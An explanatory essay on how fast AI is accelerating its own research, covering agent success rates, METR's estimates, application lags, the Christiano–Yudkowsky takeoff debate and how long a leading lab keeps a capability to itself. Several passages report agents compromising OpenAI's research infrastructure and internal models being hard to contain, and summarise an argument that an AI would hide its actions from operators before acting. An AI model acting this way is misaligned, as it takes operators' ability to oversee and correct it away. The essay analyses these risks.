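Figures from OpenAI support this. Its agent Codex, released in April 2025, carries out long computer tasks. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's employees got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63% at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. These shares overstate how common agents are outside OpenAI, because people who use agents tend to use them a lot. Only about 17% of active users at other organisations used Codex at all. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz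 et al., 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it. But OpenAI's staff are unusually skilled and don't pay for the tool, so other firms may not catch up soon.

Agents also complete more of the work researchers give them. OpenAI published its latest estimates on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table shows the share of tasks agents finished without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

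| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The doubling from 23% to 46% does not show that research is going twice as fast, or even that agents are twice as good. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of their tasks, and coding makes up the rest, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

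The estimates also leave out much of what research involves. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) said that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of agent use, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate hold research back. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once. In November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

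### From more code to better models

The best outside evidence on overall research speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If AI did account for 80% of the speedup, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

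Other measures give larger numbers, mostly because they count activity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa estimated that coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as useful as the old. Others at METR disagree with that estimate. METR (2026) asked people to judge how much AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents. If output were proportional to staff, 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, which implies a 1.7-fold gain per person.

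| What increased | By how much |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Speed of work, by users' own estimate | 3 times |
| Value of work, by users' own estimate | 1.4–2 times |
| Output per person implied by OpenAI's survey | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks | 1.9 times |

The last three figures are close to each other, but the evidence for each is weak. Two depend on people's opinions, and programmers have misjudged their own speed before. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

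Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear answers make AI look far more capable than it is at real research. Forecasters extrapolated from such tests that the best models in September could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability. Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to estimate that the figure was about 12 minutes. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because real requests can be vague or impossible, and people would fail at some of them too. But Naam also finds that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which is harder to explain by vague or impossible requests.

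More research effort does not guarantee faster progress either. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace compared public funding for renewable energy research since the 1970s with several measures of the technologies' progress, and saw surprisingly little relationship. AI research has not reached Bostrom's crossover, the point where AI does most of the work of improving itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

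### How a short lag inside the laboratory affects takeoff

Even a short lag matters once AI speeds up its own development, because it delays every new model. Suppose the next model takes 12 months to develop and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Later models then take 8, 5.3, 3.6 months and so on, and the first ten take about 35 months in total. If testing each model and putting it to work adds one month, the ten take about 45 months. The extra month lengthens the first cycle by only a twelfth but makes the tenth more than four times as long, and no cycle can be shorter than a month, however fast the research becomes.

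Safety precautions can lengthen this lag. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering on July 20, 2026, that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. The restriction therefore slowed work on the most capable model much more than it slowed the company's research as a whole.

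METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. The evidence so far supports a moderate acceleration. A short lag inside the laboratories allows for a larger one but doesn't show that it will happen, since computing power or human judgement could still limit how fast research moves.

### Will the economy give warning?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI will transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one. Companies will be trying hard to profit from AI by then, so the slightly worse one should already have large effects.

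Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He called this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown so fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people learn to control it, responded to the essay with two separate arguments in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ends abruptly.

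A small difference in ability can make a large difference in effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, but might act once it could hide everything. Progress in the underlying technology could therefore be continuous and still look sudden from outside.

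The other argument is that, because of application lags, weaker AI could exist for years without much effect on economic output. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Testing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, for example, took far longer than designing it. Similarly, an AI might be able to drive a car but not be allowed on the road.

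Christiano's conclusion depends on how much time weaker AI has to spread before much stronger AI arrives. The table assumes that adoption follows the S-shaped curve from the diffusion studies, that 1% of firms have already reorganised their work around the weaker AI, and that all firms eventually would.

| Speed of adoption (*b*) | Share after 3 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 1.8% | 6.9% |
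| 1 a year | 17% | 99.6% |

If stronger AI arrives after three years and adoption is slow, fewer than one firm in 50 will have reorganised by then. National statistics would show almost no effect, even though a weaker AI had come first, as Christiano predicted. Generative AI spread among American adults at a speed of about 0.4 a year between 2024 and 2026. Reorganisation probably spreads more slowly, because reorganising a firm is harder than trying a chatbot.

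Long lags outside the laboratories can therefore support Yudkowsky's conclusion, although people often cite them as a reason to expect a gradual transition. They support his conclusion only if AI improves quickly while adoption lags. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for slow diffusion, doubt that AI can improve that quickly, because they think AI systems have to learn partly from real use. In that case, slow adoption would also slow improvement, and weaker AI would have more time to spread.

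History also offers some support for Christiano. Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable, so AI that brought very large gains might spread faster than most earlier technologies. Yudkowsky also has to explain why the stronger AI would not face the same delays as the weaker one. The answer in the 2021 discussion is that the stronger AI could get around people and institutions and build advanced technology itself. But if it still had to build factories and wait for experiments, its effects would take time, and people might notice before it finished.

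The evidence since 2021 does not settle the disagreement. Generative AI has spread widely with only a small effect on productivity, as Yudkowsky would expect, but Christiano's four-year doubling could still come later. A warning also does not guarantee a useful response. Yudkowsky noted that during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supply.

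### How long would a leader have a capability to itself?

A developer or country has exclusive possession of a capability from the time it can use it until a rival can. The length of this period is

*W* = *D* + *F* − *L*

where *D* is the lead, *L* is the leader's application lag and *F* is the follower's. If the leader reaches the capability in month 0, it can use it in month *L*. The follower reaches it in month *D* and can use it in month *D* + *F*. A negative *W* means that the follower can use it first.

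| Lead (*D*) | Leader's lag (*L*) | Follower's lag (*F*) | Exclusive possession (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 18 months | −3 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 0 | 1 month |

If a leader and a follower take equally long to apply a capability, the leader keeps its lead, however long the lag is. But a longer lag gives the follower more opportunity to catch up. If the lag is 24 months, the follower can erase a three-month lead by cutting its own lag by an eighth, which it can do by watching the leader and avoiding its mistakes. If the leader needs only two months, the follower can't erase that lead even by applying the capability instantly. In general, a leader whose lag is shorter than its lead will be the only one with the application for some time, unless the follower reduces the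 lead itself, for example by stealing the model.

The hydrogen bomb shows how a follower can overtake the leader. Soviet physicists found the key idea about 38 months after the Americans, but the Soviet Union took only about 20 months to go from the idea to dropping a bomb from an aircraft, compared with about 64 for the United States. The first Soviet drop came six months before the first American one, which matches the formula (38 + 20 − 64 = −6).

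Rivals can also respond without copying the leader, for example by strengthening their computer security, forming alliances or threatening retaliation. A long lag gives them time to do this, but it helps little if the leader keeps the capability secret until it is ready to use.

The formula treats application as a single moment, but many capabilities build up gradually, so a short lead may put the leader only slightly ahead. Even being the only one with a capability may not bring decisive power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. A lead of a few months could be decisive only if the capability let the leader disarm its rivals or stop them from catching up.

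Faster AI research also changes how far ahead the leading laboratory is. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart. If both start to work twice as fast, the follower needs only six weeks to reach the leader's current position. If only the leader speeds up, it makes two years of progress, measured at the old pace, in the next year while the follower makes one, so the lead grows from three months to 15. The size of the lead therefore depends largely on how soon followers get AI that is equally useful for research.

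### How large are the current leads?

Public tests show only short leads between AI developers. On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Among the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

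Other estimates suggest that the gap has narrowed since late 2024, but that its size depends on the test. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a gap of almost ten months for a leading Chinese model in December 2024 and 3.4 months for a more recent one. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may prepare their models for well-known tests, so public results may make followers look closer than they are.

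A follower that stays three months behind the leader gets each capability soon after the leader does, but by then the leader has a newer one. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

These estimates cover only public models. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Suppose a company's best public model is three months ahead of its rival's, and its best internal model is four months ahead of its public one. If the rival releases everything immediately, the company's real lead is seven months. But the rival may also be holding back models, so outsiders can't simply add the two numbers.

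A company that holds a model back can use it for research immediately, while rivals can't study its answers or train their own models on them. The public also sees less of what AI can do, which makes Yudkowsky's scenario of little visible change more plausible. But Axios also reported that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A company that can't control a model can't safely use all of its abilities, so the company's lead in usable power may be smaller than its lead in capability.

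### What would favour each view?

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI making its own development much faster? | Agents do better on a fixed set of open-ended research tasks, and models improve faster for the same growth in computing power | Agent use keeps rising, but models improve at the old pace |
| Will the economy change first, as Christiano expects? | World growth rises well above 3% while AI research still depends on people | AI does most of its own research while growth stays near 3% |
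| Could one developer gain decisive power? | Leads lengthen, and the leader puts new capabilities to use before rivals reach them | Rivals match each capability within weeks, or apply it sooner than the leader |

AI companies alone hold much of the evidence for the first and third questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. Even with such data, comparisons over time may be difficult, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Companies also have a competitive reason to withhold details.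 Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers.
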